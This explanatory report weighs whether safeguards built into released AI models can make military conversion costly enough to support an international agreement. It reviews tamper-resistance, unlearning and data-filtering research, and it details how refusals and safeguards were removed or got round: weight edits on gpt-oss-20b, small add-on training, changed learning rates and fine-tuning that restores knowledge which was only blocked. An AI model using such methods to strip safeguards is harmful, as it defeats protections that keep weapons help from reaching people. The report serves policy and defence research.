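# Making released AI models costly to convert to military use, as support for an international agreement

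## What conversion involves and what a safeguard would have to achieve

A large language model is a computer program that produces text one fragment at a time. Its abilities depend on its weights, billions of numbers that its developer adjusts during training. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access to the model. Others publish the weights, so anyone can download the model, run it, change it and pass it on. Such a model is usually called an open-weight model or, more plainly, a released model.

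Conversion means changing the weights of a released civilian model so that it serves military or weapons work. A government can, for example, retrain one to plan operations, sift intelligence or help design weapons. The conversion cost is the compute, data, expertise and time this takes. It matters to any international agreement that would limit military AI, because a state that has promised not to build a military model could download a civilian one and finish the work in private. Researchers have proposed several safeguards that developers could build in before release to raise this cost. A safeguard's value depends on what conversion involves, who is attempting it, and what alternatives they have.

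### How a model gets its knowledge and its refusals

In August 2025 the American company OpenAI released two models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the smaller one has 20.9 billion weights. They fit in a file of about 14 gigabytes, and the model runs on a computer with 16 gigabytes of memory.

Training happens in stages. In pretraining, the developer feeds the model trillions of tokens (words and pieces of words) and repeatedly adjusts its weights to make it better at predicting the next one. This is the expensive part. The larger gpt-oss model took 2.1 million hours of computing on Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips, and the smaller one took a little over a tenth as many. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour, that is about $4 million for the larger model and a little over $400,000 for the smaller.

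Figures like these cover only the final training run. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), by the American research organisation RAND, gives the example of the Chinese developer DeepSeek. DeepSeek reported a cost of $5.6 million for the final training run of its V3 model, while outside analysts put the company's total spending on hardware at well over $500 million. Anyone training a comparable model from scratch also has to pay for failed experiments, or find a way to learn from other people's.

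In post-training, which follows pretraining, the developer teaches the model to follow instructions, reason through problems and use tools. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller, specialised set of data, and anyone who holds the weights can do it. *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models* (Chan, Bucknall and colleagues, 2023) says that a downloader can add capabilities "without the prohibitive expense of pretraining".

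Refusals also come from post-training. OpenAI taught the gpt-oss models to refuse a wide range of requests after pretraining them on trillions of tokens. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) reviews evidence that models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining and that developers find it hard to remove afterwards. Refusal training mostly changes how a model responds and leaves the underlying knowledge in place. Adam Hadley, director of Tech Against Terrorism, calls guardrails of this kind "a thin layer above a capable model" in *Guardrails Under Test* (2026), published by the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point.

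How thin? Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, found a way to measure something close to this. They define the complexity of a task T, at a target score δ, as the length of the shortest program P that reaches the score. Then they let the program use a model's weights, θ, without counting the weights towards its length:

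C(T_δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score of P on T, with access to θ, ≥ δ }

If a task needs a very long program without a model's weights but a very short one with them, most of the information was already in the weights. Nobody can compute the length of the shortest possible program, so the researchers built real programs from training examples, prompts or small changes to the weights, and measured those to get an upper bound. On some of the mathematics, translation and instruction-following tasks they tried, a program of 151 kilobytes was enough for strong performance. One of their models has 7 billion weights, which take up roughly 14 gigabytes at 16 bits each, so the added information is about a hundred-thousandth of the file's size.

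With a model fresh from pretraining, reaching the best scores could require megabytes or gigabytes of extra program, and post-training cut that by several orders of magnitude. A state that downloads a finished civilian model benefits from the developer's post-training as well as its pretraining. The experiments did not cover refusals or weapons work, so they support the thin-layer picture only by analogy. A short program can also bring out only what the model already contains, so 151 kilobytes may not be enough to produce knowledge that pretraining never supplied.

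### A real conversion

EdgeRunner AI, an American company that builds models for soldiers to run on their own devices, converted gpt-oss-20b and published the results. The case is unusually informative because the company worked on the model's military skill first and on its refusals later.

*EdgeRunner 20B* (FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues, 2025) describes fine-tuning a model for military skill on 1.6 million records drawn from military documents and websites. Other language models had turned the documents into questions and answers. If every record filled one of the company's 4,096-token sequences, ten passes over the data would come to about 66 billion tokens, at most a few per cent of the model's pretraining data. Question-and-answer pairs are usually much shorter than that. Finding the right settings took more than 40 full fine-tuning runs, most of them with a single pass over the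 data, so the project used more compute than one run would suggest.

The company then compared its model with GPT-5, at that time OpenAI's leading closed model, on tests of infantry work, combat medicine, cyber operations and general military knowledge. Each test ran at three levels of reasoning effort. Of the twelve comparisons, the converted model did significantly better in three and significantly worse in two, and the other seven showed no significant difference. Some of those seven are weak evidence of parity. The cyber test has only 142 questions, and at medium effort the converted model's error rate was 39% higher than GPT-5's, but the difference was not statistically significant. Still, a model that fits on a laptop performed in the same range as OpenAI's leading cloud model on this material, and conversion had barely lowered its scores on general tests.

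Extensive training on military documents also did not stop gpt-oss-20b from refusing questions. FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, tested the original model and the military version on 221 questions written by US Army veterans, who chose realistic and common queries that an AI model might treat as unsafe. Both versions answered 3.0% of them.

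The company then altered the weights to remove the refusals, and the answer rate rose to 69.5%. The average relative loss was about 2% on ten other military tests and about the same on general tests. Raising the answer rate to 93% brought the average loss on military tasks to 14%, which FitzGerald and colleagues consider unacceptable. They regard altering the weights as a stopgap and would prefer to redo the post-training without the safety data, so that there are no refusals to remove.

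This case shows that a private company could get past most of the ordinary refusal training in a good small model with a loss of about 2% in the model's performance. The result may not extend to other military tasks or to stronger safeguards. The tests cover subjects such as doctrine, first aid, logistics and vehicle maintenance, and a model that answers a soldier's questions well may be of no use to a weapons designer. OpenAI also had not designed the refusals in gpt-oss to survive a determined attempt to remove them.

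### Willingness and ability

A safeguard can target a model's willingness to help (how often it answers instead of refusing) or its ability to help (how good its answers are). The two changed separately in EdgeRunner's results. Fine-tuning on military records raised ability and left willingness at 3.0%, while removing refusals raised willingness and slightly lowered ability.

Willingness is the more fragile property. Hadley's pilot study graded nearly 2,500 responses from 27 models to requests for help with terrorism. Changing the stated reason from an openly harmful purpose to research, while keeping the technical content the same, raised the share of requests that models complied with from 17% to 42%. Third parties had already removed the safety training from two of the models, and those two complied with 89% and 100% of requests.

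A model's limited ability can be a real obstacle to conversion. Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI used its own training methods to fine-tune a version to be as dangerous as it could make it in biology, chemistry and cyber operations. Refusals were not an obstacle in that experiment, but OpenAI concluded that even this version fell short of its own policy's threshold for "High" capability as of August 2025.

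Existing safeguards differ in whether they act on a model's willingness or its ability. Refusal training acts on willingness. Data filtering, which removes chosen material before training, and unlearning, which tries to remove knowledge from a finished model, act on ability. Non-fine-tunable learning tries to stop others from adding an ability later, and hardware-locked weights are meant to work properly only on authorised chips, whatever the user wants from them. Ability safeguards are more promising against a state, because the state has to replace missing knowledge rather than just remove a tendency to refuse. But much of what makes a model useful to a military is general skill. As Hadley points out, a model that reasons like a doctoral chemist will understand explosives, and that reasoning is what makes the model worth building.

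### The adversary is a state

Much of the research on misuse concerns a different adversary. Chan and colleagues considered a small non-state group that wants to carry out a chemical attack, and Hadley gives most weight to individuals who radicalise themselves online. A lone misuser may have one graphics card, no experience of training models and no data beyond what is on the internet, so even a safeguard that took a month of skilled work and, say, $10,000 to undo would deter most of them. Size can also be an obstacle, since a model of 2.8 trillion parameters is too large to run on home hardware. Hadley calls this a logistics barrier, however, one that disappears once somebody with the means runs the model for others.

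A state-level adversary is a government with large compute, expert staff, secret data, unlimited attempts and full possession of the weights. A safeguard that works nine times out of ten will eventually fail, because the government can keep trying. Since the government has the weights, the developer cannot cut off its access or force an update. The government's secret data may include records of weapons tests, which developers could not have filtered out of the training data because they never had them.

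Two existing classifications place this adversary at the top. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and "well-resourced actors", whose expertise, money, compute and proprietary data are comparable to a developer's. It recommends judging a released model by what a well-resourced actor could extract from it through fine-tuning, regardless of how the model behaves on release. The RAND report *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) ranks the attackers who might steal weights, from amateurs up to the top-priority operations of the most capable states, which might have a thousand experts, several years and a billion dollars. Because a released model's weights are already public, such an operation can put all of those resources into conversion.

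According to the theft report, a state that has already built the infrastructure for an attack pays only the marginal cost of using it again, which is less than the full cost that analysts often ask about. A government with a data centre, a machine-learning staff and a classified archive would likewise pay much less for a conversion than a company starting from nothing. It would also pay only once, because after one successful conversion it could copy the converted model as often as it liked.

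A state still faces limits. It cannot use chips for other work while they are being used for conversion, and if it has signed an agreement, it has to keep the conversion hidden. Delay may matter more to it than expense. But there is little evidence on how well safeguards work, even against ordinary misusers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists their real-world efficacy on open-weight models as a key evidence gap.

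### The cheapest of four routes

Suppose a developer does produce a safeguard that is very expensive to undo. A state that wants a military model has no particular reason to undo it. It could use distillation, which means training a model of its own on the outputs of another. It could start from some other released model that has no such protection. Or it could train a model from scratch. A rational government will take whichever route is cheapest, so

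effective conversion cost = min (undoing the safeguard, distilling the ability, starting from an unprotected model, training from scratch)

where each entry is the cost of reaching the same military performance. Some invented numbers, in millions of dollars, show how this works.

| Situation | Undo | Distil | Unprotected model | From scratch | Effective cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 0.1 | 5 | 2 | 100 | 0.1 |
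| Strong safeguard on one model | 50 | 5 | 2 | 100 | 2 |
| Safeguard twice as strong | 100 | 5 | 2 | 100 | 2 |
| Strong safeguard on every useful released model | 50 | 5 | 50 | 100 | 5 |
| The same, and distillation made hard | 50 | 60 | 50 | 100 | 50 |

The strong safeguard is 500 times more expensive to undo, but the state pays only 20 times more because it switches to an unprotected model. Doubling the safeguard's strength after that does not raise the state's cost. Raising it further requires the developers of every useful released model to adopt the safeguard, and distillation then becomes the cheapest route, at $5 million. The strength of the safeguard determines what the state pays only when all the cheaper routes are closed. Even then, the state never has to pay more than the cost of training a model from scratch.

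The 500-fold figure overstates how much the safeguard raises the total cost of conversion, because it leaves out work the state must do on every route. The state must also assemble military data and test the result, as EdgeRunner did with its 1.6 million records. If this work costs $3 million, the strong safeguard on one model raises the total cost from $3.1 million to $5 million, an increase of about 60%.

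Some real models fit the third column. When EdgeRunner put the veterans' questions to 31 public models, DeepSeek R1, whose weights anyone can download, answered 66.7% of them without modification. That was nearly as many as EdgeRunner's own model answered after the company had removed its refusals. OpenAI found that on most of its biology evaluations, one or more existing open models came close to the version of gpt-oss-120b that it had deliberately made dangerous. Tse and colleagues argue that, in general, releasing a model adds little risk if what it offers is already cheap and accessible elsewhere. A safeguard on such a model would therefore remove little risk.

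A state converting a model would want to minimise time as well as money, and the cheapest method need not be the quickest. A state in no hurry might spend a year on a cheap method, while one that expects a war would pay for speed. The minimum resources and the minimum time needed for conversion are therefore separate quantities, and the minimum time may matter more for an agreement with inspections.

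### Three grades of legal weight

A safeguard's legal weight is the extent to which the parties to an agreement can base duties, inspection schedules or findings of breach on it. There are three grades of legal weight, and they require very different evidence.

The most demanding goal is a safeguard that makes conversion impossible, which is out of reach if taken literally. Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo the safeguards of any model, so the practical aim is to make harmful fine-tuning "sufficiently onerous". A workable version would require every route through existing models to cost at least as much as training from scratch. A released model would then give a state no head start, and the parties could ignore such models and look only for large training runs. To rely on this, they would need confidence about all four entries in the minimum.

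A safeguard can also carry weight by setting how fast inspectors must act. Let T be the time that the quickest route to conversion takes, I the interval between inspections, and R the time the other parties need to confirm a violation and respond. In the worst case a state begins the day after an inspection, so the agreement needs

I + R ≤ T

If the quickest conversion takes 120 days and a response takes 30, inspectors must come at least every 90 days. If someone then finds a 40-day method, they must come at least every 10. A safeguard can therefore support an agreement even if conversion remains possible, provided that the parties trust the estimate of T, the shortest conversion time. They need a lower bound on how long conversion would take a state working in secret, but a laboratory test gives only an upper bound, because a faster method may exist. The parties must also revise the bound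 whenever attack methods improve or a new unprotected model appears.

The least demanding grade is a duty of good conduct. The parties promise that developers on their territory will apply certain safeguards before releasing a model, and releasing a model without them is a breach. Nobody has to show that the safeguards would have stopped a state. Such a duty could be worth having for its effect on lone misusers alone, and it would also give other governments grounds to object formally to a careless release. The agreement would have to define what counts as applying a safeguard and provide a way to check that a developer has done so. The duty would not help inspectors find out whether a state has secretly converted a model. Refusal training of the kind OpenAI gave gpt-oss-20b could satisfy this duty, but on EdgeRunner's figures it could not support anything stronger.

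## The view that training can make a model resist conversion

The refusals in gpt-oss did not survive an attack on the weights, but some researchers think a developer could train a safeguard into a model before release that would survive such an attack. The goal, as Henderson, Mitchell and colleagues put it in *Self-Destructing Models* (2023), is to raise the cost of harmful fine-tuning until an adversary "would rather start from scratch". These researchers do not promise to make conversion impossible.

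The first reason to build safeguards into a model's weights is that the other controls are weak. Restricted access fails once a model leaks, as Meta's Llama did. Licences bind only people a court can reach. Export controls on chips make pretraining harder but do little to prevent fine-tuning. A safeguard in the weights is copied along with the model, and the developer pays for it only once. Henderson and colleagues considered adversaries like ours. Their examples include a government that adapts a language model to identify dissidents and someone who turns an object recogniser into a guidance system for drones.

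### Self-destructing models

Training lowers a model's loss, a number that measures its errors on some set of data. Henderson and colleagues looked for starting weights from which training on one particular task would go badly. They used meta-learning, which means choosing a model's weights according to how the model will behave after further training. Their algorithm, meta-learned adversarial censoring (MLAC), repeats four steps:

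1. Fine-tune a copy of the model on the harmful task for K steps, as an attacker would.
2. Measure the copy's loss on the harmful task along the way.
3. Change the original weights to raise those losses, and at the same time to lower the loss on a task the model is supposed to do.
4. Improve the simulated attacker's learning rate (the size of its training steps) and its output layer, so that it is a stronger opponent in the next round.

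A model can meet this objective without becoming hard to convert. On a question with two possible answers, it can get a very high loss by always giving the wrong one, but an attacker can then recover all the right answers by flipping the model's outputs. MLAC therefore also lets the simulated attacker rescale the outputs optimally before step 2.

To measure success, Henderson and colleagues compared the protected model, with weights θ, to a model with random weights θ_r. The attacker has n training examples, D_n, and tries many fine-tuning procedures f. With M as the performance measure, the advantage of starting from the released model is

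E_data = max over f of M(f(θ, D_n)) − max over f of M(f(θ_r, D_n))

If this advantage in data is zero or negative, the downloaded model is worthless for that task. The researchers also defined an advantage in compute, the computing that an attacker saves in reaching a given level of performance, but left it for later work. The compute measure is probably more relevant for a government that has a large data archive of its own.

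Henderson and colleagues ran a small experiment with BERT-tiny, a language model with only a few million weights, and a set of short professional biographies. They wanted the model to keep recognising a person's profession but be useless for identifying the person's gender. Pronouns made gender too easy to identify (even a random model passed 90% accuracy after ten examples), so the researchers replaced them all with "they" and "their". After 50,000 rounds of MLAC, they gave an attacker 50 attempts to find good fine-tuning settings, with up to 1,000 steps per attempt, and repeated the whole search six times.

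The protected model learned to recognise gender about as poorly as a model with random weights at every amount of data tested, but it still recognised professions. Simulating 16 fine-tuning steps was enough to resist attacks of up to 1,000 steps. An older technique, which strips information from a model without simulating fine-tuning, had no visible effect, so the protection seems to come from the simulation.

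The experiment does not show whether other abilities would be lost, because MLAC trained the model directly on the one ability the researchers then checked. It also provides little evidence about the cost of starting from scratch, because that cost is trivial for a model this size.

### Non-fine-tunable learning

Deng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *SOPHON*, took the idea to image models and gave it the name non-fine-tunable learning. The developer has two objectives. Fine-tuning the model in a restricted domain should cost at least as much as training from scratch, and performance in the original domain should stay where it was. Written as one quantity to minimise:

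− E[loss of φ(f_θ) on restricted data] + μ · E[loss of f_θ on original data]

Here f_θ is the model, φ is a fine-tuning procedure drawn from a set of plausible ones, E means an average, and μ sets how much the second objective counts. The minus sign means the developer wants the fine-tuned model to do badly. SOPHON alternates between the two terms. It simulates 50 updates of fine-tuning and adjusts the weights to spoil the result, then does a round of ordinary training to repair the damage.

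Simply training a model to increase the usual loss works poorly, because the updates grow larger as the model gets worse and training tends to become unstable. Deng and colleagues designed replacement losses that produce smaller updates as the model gets worse.

The main test used an image classifier with 53.9 million weights. Its original task was to sort pictures into ten easy categories, and the restricted task was CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures of animals and vehicles, on which guessing scores 10%. After 5,000 updates of fine-tuning, the protected model reached 15.2% on CIFAR-10, compared with 84.8% for the unprotected model and 62.7% for a model trained from scratch. The protection modestly lowered accuracy on the original task, from 99.6% to 96.2%. In a version for image generators, where the restricted task was generating faces, the protected model also performed worse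 after fine-tuning than a model trained from scratch.

The protection was weaker against longer attacks. An optimiser is the rule that turns errors into changes of the weights, and with some optimisers the protected model's accuracy was still climbing when the test ended. Deng and colleagues extended those attacks to about 12,500 updates. Accuracy ended at 75.6% with Adam and 78.8% with Adadelta, two common optimisers, and both results were better than training from scratch. SOPHON had used Adam in its simulated attacks, so an unfamiliar optimiser cannot explain the failure against Adam, but those simulations were very short by comparison.

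Those attacks took about ten times as much training as starting from scratch would have, which is still very little for a small image classifier. At the same ratio, attacking a large language model would take a formidable amount of training. But nobody has shown that ratio in a large language model, and Deng and colleagues say it is unclear whether their results extend beyond images. The one attempt to extend them described below, by the developers of a rival method, did not produce a usable model.

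### Rehearsing attacks on a language model

Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR) is the best-known attempt to train a modern language model to resist conversion. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2025) applied it to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a released Meta model with 8 billion weights. They made three protected models, one restricting expert knowledge in biosecurity, one in chemical security and one in cybersecurity.

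TAR starts from a model that already has a simple safeguard. Tamirisa and colleagues trained the model to turn its internal representation of hazardous text into random noise. On its own, this safeguard gives way to fine-tuning. The second stage hardens it by minimising

λ_TR · E_attack[L_TR(attack(θ); D_TR)] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ; D_retain)

The first half concerns the model after an attack:

- attack(θ) stands for the weights after a simulated attacker has fine-tuned them for up to 64 steps.
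- E_attack is an average over simulated attackers, which differ in their data and learning rates.
- D_TR is hazardous text that the simulated attacker has not trained on.
- L_TR is the tamper-resistance loss. It is low when the attacked model still has no idea which word comes next in that text, so that it spreads its guesses evenly over its whole vocabulary.

The second half protects the model's ordinary abilities. D_retain is harmless text, and L_retain is the model's prediction error on that text plus a penalty for any drift in its internal activations. The two λs are weights that the developer chooses, which were 4 and 1 for biosecurity.

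The choice of L_TR mattered. When Tamirisa and colleagues maximised the attacker's loss, as MLAC does, the model learned to make that loss rise sharply in the first few steps, after which the attacker recovered quickly. Rewarding uncertainty kept the loss high throughout the simulated attack. When they adapted the two earlier methods to the same model, MLAC gave uneven protection and reduced general ability more, while SOPHON left the model answering general-knowledge questions at close to chance.

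The models faced up to 26 attacks of 500 steps each. The tests used multiple-choice questions on expert knowledge that stands in for weapons knowledge, and guessing would score 25%. After the attacks, the undefended model scored 70.5% in biosecurity. Four other safeguards reduced this only to between 61% and 66%, while TAR reduced it to 35.2%. In chemistry, the model with TAR averaged 27.1%, compared with 47.8% for the undefended model. In cybersecurity, it averaged 28.6%, compared with 46.4%.

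For a state, the best attack matters more than the average, and in biosecurity the results varied a good deal:

| Attack on the biosecurity safeguard | Score afterwards (%) |
|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning, at learning rates TAR had simulated | 25 |
| The same, with biology data TAR had never seen | 24 |
| A different optimiser (Adadelta) | 43–44 |
| A learning rate that falls and restarts | 52–53 |
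| A learning rate ten times lower than the lowest simulated | 60–61 |
| Training a small add-on and leaving the original weights alone | 62–68 |
| No safeguard at all | 70.5 |

TAR did well against attacks that used new data, which is an achievement, since an attacker will rarely have the developer's data. It did badly when the attack method changed slightly. The most successful attack was to train a small add-on, a standard way to save memory that a hobbyist could easily use.

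Protection also reduced the model's accuracy on general knowledge, by 10.6 percentage points on average. In the biosecurity case, accuracy fell from 67.3% to 54.7%. Lowering λ_TR from 4 to 1 raised this to 62.5%, but the average score after attack also rose, to 39.9%. These figures exclude general-knowledge subjects related to the restricted one, so they do not include any damage TAR did to the model's knowledge of ordinary biology. They also do not measure how much accuracy would fall if one model were protected in all three subjects at once.

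The protected models could still learn other things. Fine-tuning the biosecurity model on economics raised its economics score by 5 points and its hazardous score by only 2.

TAR was less effective at protecting refusals. After attacks, the TAR model complied with 63.9% of harmful requests, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model. Before any attack, it complied with 31.4%, about twice the ordinary model's rate. TAR also lowered the model's conversation score from 8.1 to 6.3.

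The claimed resistance of TAR to fine-tuning fell from "thousands of steps" in the first version of *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) to hundreds in the published version. The first version reported resistance to some attacks of 5,000 steps, but other researchers then found that the result at 1,000 steps depended on the order in which the attacker shuffled the data. Tamirisa and colleagues traced this to a bug that made their test attacks reuse data orders from TAR's training.

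An attack of 500 steps is short compared with a real conversion. Most of the tests used 64 examples per step, or 32,000 in total. One pass over EdgeRunner's military records would use fifty times as many.

### Longer rehearsals, traps and slower learning

Supporters of the approach reasonably answer that the rehearsals were short because longer ones take more compute. Tamirisa and colleagues varied the length of the simulated attack from 8 steps to 64 and found that longer rehearsals gave longer-lasting protection, so a developer could perhaps make a model more resistant by using more compute.

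*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) presents a way to make that cheaper, called PATCHER. TAR needs fresh simulated attacks for each update of the defence. PATCHER simulates one attack of 300 steps, records the total change in the weights, δ, and reuses it for 1,000 updates. During those updates it minimises

α · L(θ + δ) + (1 − α) · L(θ)

where L is the loss on safe answers to harmful questions and α is a number between 0 and 1 (0.5 in the main tests). The model thus learns to answer safely both as it stands and after the attack has displaced its weights. PATCHER then simulates a new attack, for 15 rounds in all. The whole process takes a little over twice as long as ordinary safety training.

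The mathematics behind it helps to explain why short rehearsals fail. The developer wants to know which change to the weights would best protect the model after a real attack of T_test steps, but can only estimate this from a simulated attack of T_train steps. Under certain smoothness assumptions, and when the real attack is at least as long as the simulated one, the relative error σ of the estimate satisfies

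σ ≤ η · [M₋ · T_test + M₊ · G · (T_test − T_train)] + smaller terms

where η is the learning rate and the other letters are constants that describe how sharply the losses bend. The second term shrinks as the rehearsal approaches the length of the real attack. The first does not, and it grows with every step the attacker adds. This is only an upper bound, and the actual error may be much smaller, but it offers no guarantee against an attacker who can afford to keep going.

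In the main experiments the model had 1.5 billion weights and the attacker fine-tuned it for 2,000 steps. When the attacker's harmful examples came from the same collection as the rehearsals, the model complied with 18.2% of the requests in one standard test, against 56.0% after ordinary safety training. With a second collection the figures were 37.1% and 70.4%. With a third they were 71.4% and 76.1%, so most of the benefit was gone. Protection also weakened as the attacker's dataset grew, and rehearsals longer than 300 steps brought diminishing returns. The model remained about as easy to fine-tune for school mathematics as before, so PATCHER seems to avoid the heavy loss of ability that TAR caused, but it protects only the model's refusal to comply with harmful requests.

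These 2,000 steps used four examples each, or 8,000 in total, a quarter as many as a typical 500-step attack on TAR. Step counts from different papers are therefore a poor guide to which safeguard is stronger.

Other researchers try to make the model break when an attacker trains it on harmful data, rather than trying to block that training. Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, argue that earlier defences fail because the attacker can still use the gradient on harmful data (the direction in which the loss rises fastest) to work out how to change the model. Their method, SEAM, trains the model so that this gradient and the gradient on harmless data point in opposite directions, by minimising their cosine similarity. Any step that makes the model better at the harmful task then makes it worse at harmless tasks. A second term in the loss pushes the model away from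 harmful answers in advance, so that the attacker must take more steps and do more damage. A third term trains the model to refuse harmful requests.

Wang and colleagues tested models of 3 to 8 billion weights. They report that weak attacks left the models mostly harmless, strong attacks left them unusable, and models that weren't attacked kept their ordinary abilities. *CTRAP* (2025) describes a similar trap, tested on models of 7 to 9 billion weights, though it was designed mainly for companies that fine-tune models for their customers.

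A trap like this could discourage someone who has one graphics card and doesn't know what went wrong. A government would lose only one training run to a collapse, because it would still have the original file and could try again with different data or a different learning rate. SEAM also trains the two gradients to oppose each other only at the weights the developer releases. Its loss does not directly require them to stay opposed once an attacker has moved some distance from those weights.

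*Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (Rosati, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) may be the most useful recent work for judging the whole approach. It treats resistance as a matter of how fast a model can be fine-tuned. Fine-tuning steps must be small enough for the direction in which the loss curves most sharply. If a developer makes the loss curve extremely sharply in one direction, the attacker must take tiny steps in every direction, and learning becomes very slow.

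Their method, SpecDef, does this without changing what the model computes. It multiplies some of the numbers inside a layer by a large factor and inserts another layer that divides by the same factor, so in principle the model loses no ability. Treating ten layers of gpt-oss-20b takes less than 15 seconds, whereas TAR needs long simulations.

Rosati and colleagues then proved that an attacker who understands the method can undo it. The attacker restores fast learning by making the model larger, and the computation this takes grows only in proportion to the model's size. The proof covers a broad class of methods that work by slowing training, including their own. They still see a use for such methods in preventing accidental misuse and strengthening ordinary safeguards, but they think researchers will need a different kind of method to stop a motivated attacker. This is a significant concession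 from people who build these safeguards, and it matters for military conversion because a state is about as knowledgeable as an attacker could be.

### Attacks that nobody rehearsed

All the methods that simulate attackers train the model to minimise the average success of the attacks that somebody thought to include. A state trying to convert the model will look for the single best attack, which may not be among them, and it can read the paper that describes the defence.

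The models also learned to resist some attacks they had not seen in training, which a useful safeguard must do. BERT-tiny resisted attacks about sixty times longer than those simulated in its training, and TAR held against attacks that used unfamiliar biology data. But the experiments do not show how to predict which changes to an attack a safeguard will survive. TAR held against new data but failed when the attacker used a lower learning rate, a combination few people would have predicted.

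Tamirisa and colleagues hope to close such gaps one at a time. An early version of TAR was weak against attackers who mixed training on harmless text with training on hazardous text. After they added a similar attack to the rehearsals, the score recovered by the mixed-training attack fell from 58.7% to 29.7%, and protection against the other attacks also improved. Much of computer security works this way, but software vendors can keep sending out patches after release. Tamirisa and colleagues accept that attackers can eventually get round tamper resistance, and regard it as a supplement to other measures.

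Outside testing therefore matters more than the developers' own results, but researchers have little agreement on how to do it. *TamperBench* (2026) tries to address this by running nine attacks on 21 models. For comparison, *Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports that removing hazardous material from the data before pretraining withstood up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of fine-tuning.

### From a narrow task to "military use"

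Each experiment had a restricted task that someone could specify. Henderson and colleagues assume that the developer knows the harmful use and has data that represent it. Both conditions are easy to meet for gender in biographies or pictures in CIFAR-10, and even biosecurity has a recognisable literature to draw on.

SOPHON describes training losses that differ in how much they block. One uses labelled examples to block a single task, such as judging a person's race from a photograph, and leaves others possible. Another needs no labels and blocks every classification of that kind of picture. A developer who wanted to prevent military use of an image model would have to choose between them. The first would require a list of every military judgement worth blocking, and the second would also stop civilians from using the model to classify pictures of vehicles.

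This is harder with language, because much military knowledge, such as the first aid in EdgeRunner's tests, is also civilian knowledge. TAR's objective pushes the weights in opposite directions for restricted and harmless text, which works tolerably well when the two differ, but a manual on treating blast injuries belongs in both categories. The more such text there is, the more ordinary ability the developer must give up, and restricting biosecurity knowledge alone already reduced that ability by more than 12 points. The developer also cannot use a state's classified records to simulate attacks during training.

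Random weights were a fair comparison for a small model that sorts biographies, but a state that starts from scratch on a military language model has to teach it language, reasoning and general knowledge before teaching it anything military. To remove the head start that a released model gives an attacker, a safeguard would have to make all those general skills unavailable to anyone who trains the model on military text, while leaving them available to everyone else.

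TAR does something a little like this. When it kept scores on hazardous subjects low after an attack, general ability was low too. Tamirisa and colleagues point out that this can hurt innocent users, who have to keep restricted material out of their own training data or end up with a poor model. Most of them would never notice if the restricted subject were narrow, such as chemical weapons. But if it were military use, an ambulance service or a haulage company could ruin its model by training it on the company's own manuals.

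## The view that weapons knowledge should be kept out of the model

TAR and similar methods leave hazardous knowledge in the model and try to stop an attacker from recovering it. Other researchers would rather keep that knowledge out of the model altogether. They argue that an attacker cannot extract what a model never learned, so one who wants weapons expertise would have to train the model on the subject. That requires suitable material and someone able to recognise it, neither of which an attacker needs just to remove a model's refusals.

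A developer can keep weapons knowledge out of a model by filtering it from the training data or by removing it after training, which is called unlearning. Unlearning is much cheaper for a developer who already has a model, but it has mostly failed against attackers who have the weights.

### Unlearning after training

Much of the research relies on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark (WMDP), which Li and colleagues published in 2024. It consists of the multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity that Tamirisa and colleagues used to test TAR. The questions are fairly harmless in themselves, so researchers can publish them. The biology part comes with 24,453 scientific papers that a model should forget and 66,360 papers on general biology that it should remember.

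Li and colleagues also proposed a way to do the forgetting, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU). As a language model reads, each of its layers produces a list of numbers, called activations, that represents the text so far. RMU picks one layer and retrains the model to minimise

E[‖h_θ(x) − c·u‖²] over hazardous text + α · E[‖h_θ(x) − h_0(x)‖²] over harmless text

Here h_θ(x) is the retrained model's activations on text x, and h_0(x) is the original model's. The vector u points in a random direction, c sets its length, and α sets the weight of the second term. The first term pushes the activations on hazardous text towards a meaningless target, so the later layers receive noise. The second term keeps the activations on harmless text as they were.

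This objective blocks the model from using what it learned but doesn't delete the knowledge, so fine-tuning can restore access to it. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) review the attacks on unlearning and refusal training and conclude that a few hundred steps of fine-tuning can restore the lost ability at negligible cost.

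An experiment in *Deep Ignorance* shows particularly clearly that the knowledge was still in the model. It used circuit breaking, a relative of RMU that pushes the activations on hazardous text at right angles to their original direction. The researchers fine-tuned a circuit-broken model on ordinary Wikipedia articles, with no hazardous papers, and its scores on the biology questions soon rose again. General articles could hardly have taught it specialist virology, so the training must have disturbed the block on knowledge already in the weights.

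### Filtering before training

The same researchers, from the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI and the UK government's AI Security Institute, gave models with filtered training data the same Wikipedia treatment, and those models' scores on the biology questions did not change. This is good evidence, at least for this kind of knowledge, for the basic claim that a model cannot release knowledge from papers it was not trained on.

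Their filter has two stages. The first uses a list of specialist terms that a language model extracted from the WMDP papers. It keeps any document that contains fewer than two of these terms, which was about 92% of the pretraining documents. In the second stage, a small language model that the researchers trained on nearly 200,000 labelled documents estimates how likely each remaining document is to contain the unwanted knowledge, and the filter removes those that score above a threshold. The small model takes more compute than a word search, but it only has to run on about 8% of the documents.

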